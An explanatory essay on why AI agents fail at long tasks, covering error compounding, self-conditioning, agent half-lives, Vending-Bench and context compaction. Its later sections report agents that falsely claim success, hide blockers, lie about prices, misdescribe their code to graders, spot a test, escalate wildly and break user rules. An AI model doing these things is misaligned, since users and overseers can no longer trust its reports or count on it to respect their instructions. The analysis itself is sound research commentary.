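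These shares are a poor guide to how GPT-4 failed, because 19 of the 27 models were open-source, most of them much weaker, and they dominate the totals. GPT-4 succeeded in 78% of its household runs, so it can't have ended 64.1% of them with an invalid action. The puzzle figure also partly reflects the rules, because agents kept guessing until they solved the puzzle or ran out of turns.

Forgetting hardly appears in these counts. Only two older models exceeded their context limit, but the scaffold cut the oldest messages whenever the message history passed about 3,500 tokens. If an agent repeated the same steps because it had lost an early message, Liu and colleagues would have recorded the failure as running out of turns. When METR compared models up to 2025, it cited AgentBench as related work but used other tasks.

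METR's own count is smaller but more informative, because it separates two models and people read every run. Kwa and colleagues randomly sampled failed runs from the tests they used to estimate time horizons. They took 31 by GPT-4 1106, the November 2023 version, and 32 by o1, which OpenAI released in 2024 and trained to reason at length before answering. They gave each run one label.

| Main reason for failure | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
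|---|---|---|
| Repeated failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoned the task early | 8 | 16 |
| Reasoned or calculated wrongly | 6 | 7 |
| Planned badly or chose the wrong tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

It is fairly safe to conclude that o1 had stopped looping, but not that it had started giving up instead.

The table's two columns cover different tasks, because o1 succeeded at more tasks than GPT-4 and its failures came from the harder ones that remained. Kwa and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for o1's many abandoned runs, along with quirks of o1 itself. The table also shows shares of failures rather than shares of all attempts. GPT-4 abandoned 26% of its failed runs and o1 abandoned 50%, so if o1 failed about half as often, the two models abandoned roughly the same share of all attempts. The same adjustment strengthens the result for looping, because o1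 repeated itself in a smaller share of its failures and also had fewer failures.

The samples are also small. If both models were equally likely to loop when they failed, a gap as large as 12 against 2 would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time (Fisher's exact test). For 8 against 16 abandoned runs, the figure is about 7%. The differences in reasoning and planning are only one or two runs each, which is too small to support a conclusion.

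The models also ran in different scaffolds. GPT-4's scaffold had it propose one action at a time. Kwa and colleagues gave o1 a different one because o1 seemed to struggle with using tools and acting as an agent. At each step, o1 wrote a plan, three actions that followed it and three chosen without regard to it. It then scored all six, and the scaffold carried out the one with the highest score. An agent that always has three alternatives to its current plan is probably less likely to repeat a failed command, so some of the improvement may come from the scaffold rather than the model.

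Finally, giving each run only one label hides how one failure leads to another. The 2023 Harvard run included a bad handover, an unconvincing web page and a loop, so a person choosing one label could justify several choices. Similarly, an agent might misread an error, repeat the same command five times and then quit, but its run would count in only one row of the table.

The label for abandoned runs also covers agents that submitted a nonsensical answer midway and agents that submitted a solution without checking it, often before they had read all the relevant code. Some of o1's 16 runs may therefore be closer to falsely declaring success than to giving up. The agents had no good reason to stop, because METR had confirmed that a person could complete every task from the instructions given.

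## Do small errors add up until a long task fails?

In METR's Harvard run, the agent left out one fact at its first handover, and everything it did afterwards concerned the wrong student. Many accounts of agent failure generalise from runs like this. They describe error compounding, in which an agent occasionally makes a small mistake, later steps rely on earlier ones, and on a long enough task some mistake eventually spoils the result. This can happen without any special weakness in planning, persistence or tools.

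### The formula

Let *p* be the chance that an agent gets one step right. Suppose that *p* is the same at every step, that the steps succeed or fail independently of each other, and that a single wrong step ruins the task. The agent then has to get all *n* steps right, and its chance of doing so is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

Setting this to one half and taking logarithms gives the number of steps at which the agent succeeds half the time:

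$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln(0.5)}{\ln(p)}$$

| Accuracy per step | Success after 10 steps | Success after 50 steps | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | about 693 steps |

For accuracies close to 100%, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5%, for example, moves the horizon from 69 steps to about 138. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a gain that looks negligible on a test of short questions can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

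Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that small errors do add up. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he defined *e* as the probability that any one token takes the model outside the set of correct answers, so the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. He called language models that write one token after another "doomed" and said the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign. He had shown a slide with the same message at a debate in March 2023, the month AutoGPT appeared, and he was still making the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

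LeCun's *n* counts tokens, so at the same error rate his version gives a much lower chance of success than one that counts steps. An agent that writes 500 tokens at each of 50 steps produces 25,000 tokens. To succeed half the time, it could make a fatal error on no more than about one token in 36,000. But most tokens are not that important, because the model can phrase a thought in many ways without changing the command that follows.

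The definition of *e* also assumes the point in dispute, because it counts a token as an error only if the answer can never be correct again. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether errors are independent and unrecoverable in trained systems with a way to check their work. That is an empirical question, and the answer differs for each of the formula's assumptions.

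### Errors that the agent repairs

The assumption that one wrong step ruins the task is the easiest to doubt. A misspelt command produces an error message, and the agent can try again. If the agent catches and repairs a share *r* of its errors, only the remainder are fatal, and its effective accuracy per step is

$$p' = 1 - (1 - p)(1 - r)$$

If an agent has 95% accuracy per step and repairs 80% of its errors, its fatal error rate is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. It then gets as far as an agent with 99% accuracy that repairs nothing, and its 50% horizon rises from 14 steps to 69. If each repair takes five extra steps, the run becomes about a quarter longer, and about 55 of the 69 steps are actual progress, which is still four times the original horizon.

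The 80% figure is only an illustration, and the agents of 2023 probably repaired far fewer of their errors. METR most often attributed the failures of GPT-4's November 2023 version to repeating failed actions. A failed action usually leaves some sign in the next prompt, so these agents often had the information they needed and didn't use it.

An error that produces no error message is harder to repair, because the model has to find it by rereading its own work. AutoGPT's designers relied on this kind of review when they had GPT-4 criticize itself at every step. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues asked models to review and revise their answers to reasoning problems without outside information. Accuracy tended to fall, because the models also changed correct answers to wrong ones. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but their researchers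 had used the right answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

In a 2024 reply, Dancheng Liu and colleagues argued that language models do have this ability. They found that it depends on turning off the randomness in the model's choice of words and on wording the prompt neutrally, since asking the model to find the mistake suggests that there is one. The disagreement has narrowed but not ended. A 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues still lists, among the field's important negative findings, that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning unless the model has something external to check against.

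So the share of errors an agent can repair depends on the task as well as the model. A programming agent can run its code and see which tests fail, but the weather-report agent received only confirmation that the scaffold had saved its file.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula also treats *p* as constant and each step as independent of the last. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task that gave a model the plan and all the knowledge it needed, so it only had to carry out the steps. The plan was a sequence of words, and the knowledge was a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7.

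They ran seven open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3 families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size). The models had to give the total without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first word. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs.

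A constant error rate can't explain both results. A model with constant accuracy would fall to 50% by the fifteenth turn if it got 95.5% of turns right, which is clearly worse than almost perfect. Accuracy must therefore have dropped during the run, and the turn-by-turn scores confirm this. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline isn't just one early mistake carried forward.

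The task was hard because the models had to keep track of a changing total while also looking things up. When the researchers tested lookups and additions separately, with no total to maintain, the models remained nearly perfect over long runs. When they supplied the numbers directly and asked for a running total, accuracy declined slowly.

Two things could explain the decline. The prompt gets longer at every turn, and models often do worse with long prompts. The prompt also fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

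Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. But accuracy fell further when the researchers raised the share of errors in the history, even though the prompt stayed the same length. They call this self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more mistakes when its context already contains its own mistakes. They attribute it to training, which rewards a model for predicting how a text is likely to continue, because a record full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. Continuing a pattern in this way is useful when a user puts correct examples in a prompt.

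Larger models lasted for more turns. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. But they were still subject to self-conditioning, becoming steadily less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose.

Training a model to reason before answering stopped earlier errors from lowering its later accuracy, at least on this task. The Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, which their developers trained with reinforcement learning, a method that has a model attempt tasks and adjusts it towards the behaviour that scored well. In this mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking the Gemma3 models for step-by-step reasoning did not have this effect, so the training may matter more than the reasoning. Sinha and colleagues also noticed that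 the thinking models did not refer back to their earlier totals, presumably because they added up the words afresh.

A model can start afresh when all the words are still in the prompt, but an agent can't always do so. If it has emailed the wrong person or saved invented figures to a file, it has changed the situation it is working in, and later steps may depend on the mistake.

The researchers tried two other remedies on the running sum:

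- They told models to check the previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before every turn. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checking used up their context windows sooner and they then collapsed faster. The thinking models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.
- They removed all but the most recent turns from the prompt. This worked well, because the task requires only the last total. Many real tasks depend on something much earlier.

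Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 could not get past six without written reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, handled more than 100. Among the leading models of mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. Taking a model's most common answer over many attempts helped only slightly, even when it used as many tokens as reasoning did.

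Applying this finding to AutoGPT is partly guesswork, because the experiment did not include GPT-4. But the GPT-4 of 2023 had no comparable training in reasoning, and AutoGPT's memory may have made the problem worse. It retrieved whatever most resembled the current situation, so an agent about to repeat a failed download was likely to have its previous failed downloads in the prompt.

For evidence from more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues searched other researchers' annotations of failed agent runs for descriptions of agents repeating earlier mistakes until the run collapsed. They estimate that this happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a household described in text. These figures are probably best read as upper limits, because an agent may also repeat itself when it has no other useful command, and the annotations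 don't distinguish this from self-conditioning.

### A half-life for agents

It is difficult to count the steps of a real task, since one agent may write a program in a single step and another may take twenty. The philosopher Toby Ord got round this by using time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, starts from the tests in which Kwa and colleagues compared agents' success rates with the time skilled people need for the same tasks. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that it is equally likely to fail in each minute of work, with the minutes measured by how long a person would take. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

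$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where *h* is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% time horizon. Radioactive atoms follow the same curve. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, but only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. A long stretch of good work gives it no protection, which would fit the sudden derailments of agents that ran Vending-Bench's simulated vending-machine business.

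If the model is right, a task works like a long chain of subtasks that the agent must all get right, and agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. Ord noticed that people seem to do better. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours. If their chance of failing had stayed constant over time, their success rate at 12 hours would have been 6%, but it was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, but also that the data mixed people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern.

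Under the half-life model, an agent's 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the METR data Ord first used, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues report that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across their models, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while METR's ratios give 10 to 15 minutes, so agents fail at short tasks more often than a constant hazard predicts.

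In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here *s* sets the timescale and *k* sets how the hazard changes. A *k* of 1 gives Ord's original model. With a smaller *k* the hazard falls as the task goes on, and with a larger *k* it rises. Hamilton estimated *k* at around 0.6 for the agents and 0.37 for people. METR's ratios give similar values for agents, since an 80% horizon four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon corresponds to a *k* between 0.82 and 0.63. Ord concluded that the further an agent gets into a task, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

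That would count against error compounding, and especially against self-conditioning, which should make the risk rise. But in a footnote to his first paper, Ord had described another way to get the same curve. Suppose that half the tasks in a test have a half-life of 20 minutes for some agent and the other half have a half-life of three hours. The hazard is constant within each task. Averaged over all the tasks, the agent's 50% horizon is about 50 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 12.5 minutes, a quarter as long. The hazard seems to fall only because the longest successes all come from the easier kind of task.

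### The same task, run again

Running an agent several times on each task can show how much the tasks differ. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports such runs for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

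For tasks of those lengths, Ord's formula, which assumes a single half-life, gives success rates between 63% and 40%. METR usually runs each task six times. At those rates, all six runs would end the same way on only 3% to 7% of tasks, but GPT-5's runs did so on about two thirds.

GPT-5's failures near its horizon therefore depended mostly on the task rather than on chance. It failed certain tasks on every attempt and reliably completed others of the same length. Errors may still have compounded within each task, as long as the error rate varied enough between tasks. On a task of 30 steps, an error rate of 0.1% per step leads to six successes in six attempts about 84% of the time, and a rate of 15% leads to six failures about 95% of the time. But an error rate of 15% per step is not small, and it suggests that the task includes something the agent does badly.

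In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) uses repeated runs to test Ord's revised view directly. He first proves that the usual horizon curve can't be used to test this view, because a curve on which the risk seems to fall can come from tasks on which it falls, stays constant or rises, depending on how the tasks vary in difficulty.

Pairs of runs contain the missing information. If the hazard is constant within a task, the chance of succeeding twice is

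$$\left(2^{-t/h}\right)^2 = 2^{-2t/h}$$

which is the chance of succeeding once at a task twice as long. This holds for every value of *h*, so it also holds for the average over a mixture of tasks, provided that the mixture is the same at every length. Two successes at one-hour tasks should be as likely as one success at two-hour tasks. If the hazard falls within a task, two successes should match a single success at a task more than twice as long, and if it rises, less than twice as long.

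Zhao applied this to two releases of METR's data. For the leading models, succeeding twice at a task was about as likely as succeeding once at a task only a median of 1.3 times as long in the older release, and 1.4 times as long in the newer one. He found that the data did not clearly show a falling risk for any model, and in the older release they pointed to a rising risk for the five leading models. The newer release is less clear, because the sign of a rising risk disappears for all ten leading models if the analysis includes only the tasks for which METR had timed people.

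Self-conditioning would produce a rising risk of failure. The same pattern would appear if longer tasks were harder for agents in ways that human working time doesn't capture, and Zhao stresses that METR's data aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. Distinguishing them would require repeated runs of the same task at each of several lengths. The running sum is a task that can be tested this way, but it is very artificial.

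### How consistent current models are

Later models make fewer errors per step, but they still make some on work that people find trivial. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants.

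Independent errors are enough to explain a drop of that size, since four answers that each have a 97% chance of being right are all right 89% of the time. If an agent got 97% of its steps right and could never repair an error, it would have only a 50% chance of finishing a 23-step task. Agents now finish software tasks that take a skilled person many hours, so either most of the steps are easier for them than these questions or they repair many of their mistakes.

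The exam can't show which, because each question is a single exchange with no tools and no chance to try again. It also measures the models at their weakest, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. 73% of the wrong answers involved reading an image, which many programming agents rarely need to do.

### How much this explains about 2023

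The formula can also be used to calculate the accuracy per step from a success rate and a number of steps. GPT-4's scores in AgentBench imply an accuracy of 99.3% per turn on the household tasks (78% success over about 35 turns) and 90% per turn on the command line (42% success over about eight turns).

AutoGPT did worse on GAIA, where it answered 14.4% of the easiest questions correctly. A person usually needs at most five steps for these questions, and over five steps that score implies an accuracy of 68% per step. AutoGPT may well have taken more steps than a person would. If it took twenty, the implied accuracy would be 91% per step, but much of the problem would then be the extra steps.

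Compounding is therefore enough to explain why no early agent built a business. Even with a 99.3% success rate per step, the best of these figures, an agent that never repaired an error would complete a 300-step project about 12% of the time, and starting a company takes far more than 300 steps. Compounding explains much less about GPT-4 agents' failures on short tasks, where the error rate per step was too high to call small. Self-conditioning probably contributed to the loops. But METR found repeated mistakes in only 30% to 40% of the failures, both in its 2023 test and in its later sample of GPT-4 runs, so self-conditioning could not explain most failures even if it caused all the repeated mistakes.

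## Did the agents lose track of the goal, or give up on it?

An agent may also fail at a long task because it does not persist. It may lose information it needs, such as what it has already tried and what the user has ruled out, or it may stop working before it reaches the goal. Either problem can occur alone. An agent can quit despite having a complete record of its work, or repeat the same search for hours because nothing in its prompt shows that it already ran that search.

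### What the early agents lost

The agents lost the record of their own work, but the goal itself was rarely missing. AutoGPT's scaffold put the agent's goals into every prompt, and BabyAGI's sent the overall objective with each new task.

The simplest scaffolds dropped the oldest messages when the window was full. GPT-4's standard window had room for about ten steps, so by step 30 the first 20 steps were gone. If the model had found at step 5 that a website blocked downloads, it might try the site again at step 30 because that result was no longer in its window.

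Other scaffolds summarised the older steps, which keeps a little of everything. But each new summary is partly a summary of the last one, so details get lost along the way. If a detail has a 90% chance of being kept each time, it has about a 35% chance of remaining after ten summaries. The model writing the summary also has to predict which details will matter later. In METR's Harvard run, the summary used for the fake login page evidently left out too much.

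AutoGPT's vector database kept everything, but the scaffold had to choose which entries to bring back. A common way to compare two embeddings *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The value is close to 1 when two texts are about the same thing, but a text on the same topic may not help with the next decision. When an agent is ordering more cola, the search may return five old cola orders and miss a note that the supplier has closed, because the note never mentions cola. The formula also ignores dates, so an abandoned plan can rank above the plan that replaced it.

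### Why a larger window was not enough

By early 2025 many models accepted between 100,000 and 2 million tokens, so most histories no longer had to be cut. But models do not use all parts of a long text equally well. *Lost in the Middle*, by Nelson Liu and colleagues, found that older models made poor use of information halfway through a long prompt. *Governance Decay* (Shiyang Chen, 2026) cites several later tests, including RULER (2024), in which performance fell as the input grew. Hong, Troynikov and Huber named the effect "context rot" in 2025.

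The effect depends on the model and the task. In the running-sum experiment, length alone hurt mainly the smaller models. An agent also has to act on the facts it finds in a long text, so a test of persistence needs a long run in which it does that.

### Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is such a test, built from steps that are easy one at a time. The agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and has to make a profit. It can search the web, read and send email, check its balance and stock, and skip to the next day. It instructs a second agent, which stands in for a human or robot helper, to do work at the machine, such as restocking, setting prices and collecting cash. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using information about real wholesalers. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weekday, the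 month, the weather and the range of products.

A run lasts 2,000 messages, unless the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. At each step the scaffold shows the model the last 30,000 tokens of history. The model can save other information in a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries or a vector database. Most runs took five to ten hours and used about 25 million tokens, more than 800 times what the model could see at once, so most of those tokens must be recent history that the scaffold sent repeatedly.

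Backlund and Petersson planned five runs per model, and one person with no experience of the task played for five hours. Net worth is cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price, so any figure below the starting $500 is a loss.

| | Average net worth at the end | Worst run | Average days until sales stopped | Average days until memory was full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
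| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | still selling at day 67 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Every model lost money in its worst run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the highest average net worth, but its net worth grew in only three of its five runs, compared with four of five for o3-mini. In its best run, Sonnet tracked its remaining stock and average daily sales throughout, and found that it sold more at weekends, which the human player missed.

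The failed runs usually began when the model misread a delivery date. A supplier's email gave an expected date, and on the morning of that date the model treated the goods as delivered, although they might arrive later in the day. It told a second agent to restock the machine, which reported that the items weren't there. The model could have waited for the email confirming delivery, but it tried to find someone to fix the problem instead.

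In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, Sonnet misread the bankruptcy rule and concluded that ten days without sales meant failure. It emailed an imaginary executive team, announced that it was closing the business and, when the $2 daily fee continued, wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. Shortly afterwards it said it had $476 left, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days. It kept answering the scaffold's automatic reminders to continue by saying that the business was dead.

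Other models failed differently from much the same start. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its commands in ordinary prose, which the scaffold couldn't execute, and made no working tool call for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, just before a delivery, and then accused the supplier of keeping its money. It emailed him every day, shortening the deadline from 30 days to one second.

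### Had the agents forgotten anything?

Backlund and Petersson argue that memory limits did not cause the breakdowns. Their main statistic is the correlation between the last two columns of the table, which is only 0.167. That low figure depends on Gemini 2.0 Pro, and excluding that model raises the correlation to 0.81 across the other eight. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst results are identical, which suggests that they come from a single run.

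A high correlation wouldn't show that full memories cause breakdowns either, because an agent that does little each day takes more days to fill its memory and to reach any other event, including a breakdown.

Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their memory had filled, with Sonnet stopping an average of 51 days later. The prompt was no longer growing by then, so its growing length can't be the whole explanation. But the scaffold starts dropping old messages once the memory is full, so these delays are compatible with forgetting.

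The logs are clearer evidence against forgetting. Deliveries took a few days, and Sonnet needed 51 days on average to fill its context window, so the email with the delivery date was very probably still in the prompt when the model misread it. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of history than with 30,000 or 10,000. Each setting had only five runs and the results varied widely, so this is weak evidence that a longer history does harm, but it doesn't support the idea that the agent simply needed more memory.

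Once a run had gone wrong, the messages already in the model's context may have kept it from recovering. A model whose context window is full of alarmed emails is likely to write another, as self-conditioning would predict, though Backlund and Petersson did not test this. A few runs did recover. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash stopped doing useful work at around message 245 and began narrating its own despair in the third person. More than 800 messages later, the agent in its story noticed the date on an old email, and the model restocked the machine and made some sales.

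### A full simulated year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, first released in 2025, extends the business to a full year, which takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. Suppliers may now cheat, deliver late or go bankrupt, and customers demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders, and its score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

According to Andon Labs, the top models now use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no decline in performance. In the first version of Vending-Bench, every model had on average stopped selling before the end of its run. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 24 September 2026) gives average balances of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5.

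They still earn much less than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* quotes an estimate from Andon Labs that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, four times GPT-6 Astra's result. Andon Labs calculated this from $206 a day for 302 days, so nobody has shown that a person would achieve it. But models that work steadily all year and still miss three quarters of the possible profit probably lack commercial judgment more than persistence.

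A low score can also have causes other than forgetting the goal or giving up, and the final balance alone is not enough to identify them. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the newest models, came only twelfth, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model recognised the benchmark and recalled from the original paper how the simulation calculates sales. It correctly suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of a test. It also placed only small orders and so missed the wholesale discounts.

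Other researchers have since built similar tests. *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulations of online shops, a supermarket and a cross-border store, and notes that final results alone explain little about why an agent succeeded. Simulated profits may not carry over to real businesses. Those displayed on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* show at most four sales each, and all are losing money.

### Drifting away from a goal that is still in the prompt

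An agent can gradually stop following instructions that are still in its prompt. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by comparing agents with a neutral baseline. They put some agents in surroundings that offered a competing goal. Others first had to pursue a different goal as a means to the real one, as an agent raising money for a charity might first run a profitable shop. They tested whether the agent would return to the original goal or carry on with what it had been doing.

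All the agents Arike and colleagues tested drifted from their goal to some degree. They drifted more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and when something in their environment pushed against the goal. The runs exceeded 100,000 tokens, and the agents became more likely to continue existing patterns as the context grew, which the researchers think contributes to the drift. A one-line goal at the top of the prompt then competes with hundreds of examples of the agent doing something else. The follow-up *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which builds on the same code, also attributes drift to pressure from the context.

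This may be what happened to the 2023 agent that moved from waterproof shoes to shoelaces. If its recent history contained a few pages about shoelaces, another search about them would have been a natural continuation. But nobody published that agent's full prompts, and it could equally have followed an interesting link.

### Rules that vanish in a summary

Modern scaffolds rely heavily on compaction, which replaces the older part of a run's record with a summary so the run still fits in the context window. If the summary omits an instruction, the agent can't follow it. Shiyang Chen tested how often this leads agents to break rules.

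Each test first gave the agent a rule, for example never to email anyone outside the company. The agent then worked through a long series of harmless tasks until the scaffold compacted the history. Finally, the user asked for something that would break the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer, and a program checked the resulting tool call for a violation. The tests covered nine rules and seven models.

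With the full history in the prompt, no model broke a rule. After the history had been compacted into a summary once, the models broke rules in 30% of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 did so in 59%. Another model checked whether the summaries from five of the models kept the rule. Agents never broke the rule when their summary included it, but broke it 38% of the time when their summary left it out.

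A further experiment with the model GLM-5.1 supports the view that the missing rule caused the violations. GLM-5.1 obeyed every time when it saw the uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It committed violations in 60% of cases when it saw a summary without the rule, and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary. Violations also varied with the model that wrote the summary, from 7% of the time when GLM-5.1 worked from its own summaries to 53% with summaries by DeepSeek's model.

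Compaction mostly weakened rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit of $100. Violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with only 6 for rules that the models' training already supports, such as not deleting a production database. An agent that still refuses obviously dangerous requests may therefore have lost the instructions its user cared about.

Shiyang Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so the 30% is not an estimate for typical products. Compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in the system message, the fixed instructions that many scaffolds preserve. AutoGPT's scaffold gave its goals and constraints the same protection by repeating them in every prompt, but this did not cover anything the user typed later or the agent discovered along the way.

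### Stopping too early

An agent that stops working too early fails even if it has kept the information it needs. In the failed runs that METR's reviewers read, both GPT-4 and o1 often abandoned the task early. One possible reason is that the models were trained as chatbots. In a conversation, a model normally gives a plausible answer and waits for the user, but an agent that does this ends its run.

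A scaffold can keep a run going with automatic reminders, as Vending-Bench's did, but that doesn't make the agent's steps useful. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept writing messages about a business on the verge of collapse when it still had about half of its starting money. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck skipping from one day to the next.

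Haiku and Sonnet had the opposite fault. They persisted without checking the beliefs behind their efforts. Haiku never stopped pursuing its supplier, and Sonnet took its complaint as far as the FBI.

### Reporting success anyway

When an agent stops early, reporting success is worse than admitting that it stopped, because the user doesn't learn that work remains. The survey by Chen and colleagues still listed declaring half-finished code complete among the typical failures of agents in July 2026.

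In 2023, false reports often described work that had never happened, like the test readers AutoGPT invented for Piltch's Windows tutorial. Newer models do far more of the work, so their false reports can be harder to spot. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on the problem, which it calls "blocker deception".

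Suppose a user asks for a sales report based on four quarterly files, one of which is missing. An agent that estimates the missing quarter and says so has done something useful. If it doesn't mention the estimate, the user receives a report that looks finished and has no reason to check it. In that case the agent kept going, arguably for too long, and its mistake was failing to tell the user about the estimate.

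Claude Fable 5.2 may have a similar problem. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that the model rarely cheated in tests designed to tempt models into taking shortcuts. In some cases that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the model's account was so convincing that peralice first suspected the grader was wrong. peralice then found that the model had claimed to use different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

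Training may cause some of this. If a grader rewards reports that look complete, a model can learn to write them whether or not the work is done. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at what an AI grader would value, which may differ from what the user wanted. He thinks this is why it often takes on more than the user asked for. This is a commentator's judgment, not a measurement, but it would explain how a model can become more capable and less candid about its obstacles at the same time.

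It can be hard to tell whether a model lied about something or lost the information. Andon Labs uses a sensible test in its vending simulation. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda. Thirteen steps later, it told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. Under this test, the false price counts as a lie rather than a memory failure.

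### Notes, summaries and fresh sessions

Developers now usually combine several remedies for lost information. Compaction keeps a run within its context window. The agent can also save selected facts in notes outside the window and read them again later. A progress file is a more organised note that lists what is finished, what failed and what comes next. With such a file, the scaffold can end a session and start a fresh one in which the model sees only the original goal, the file and the current state of the work.

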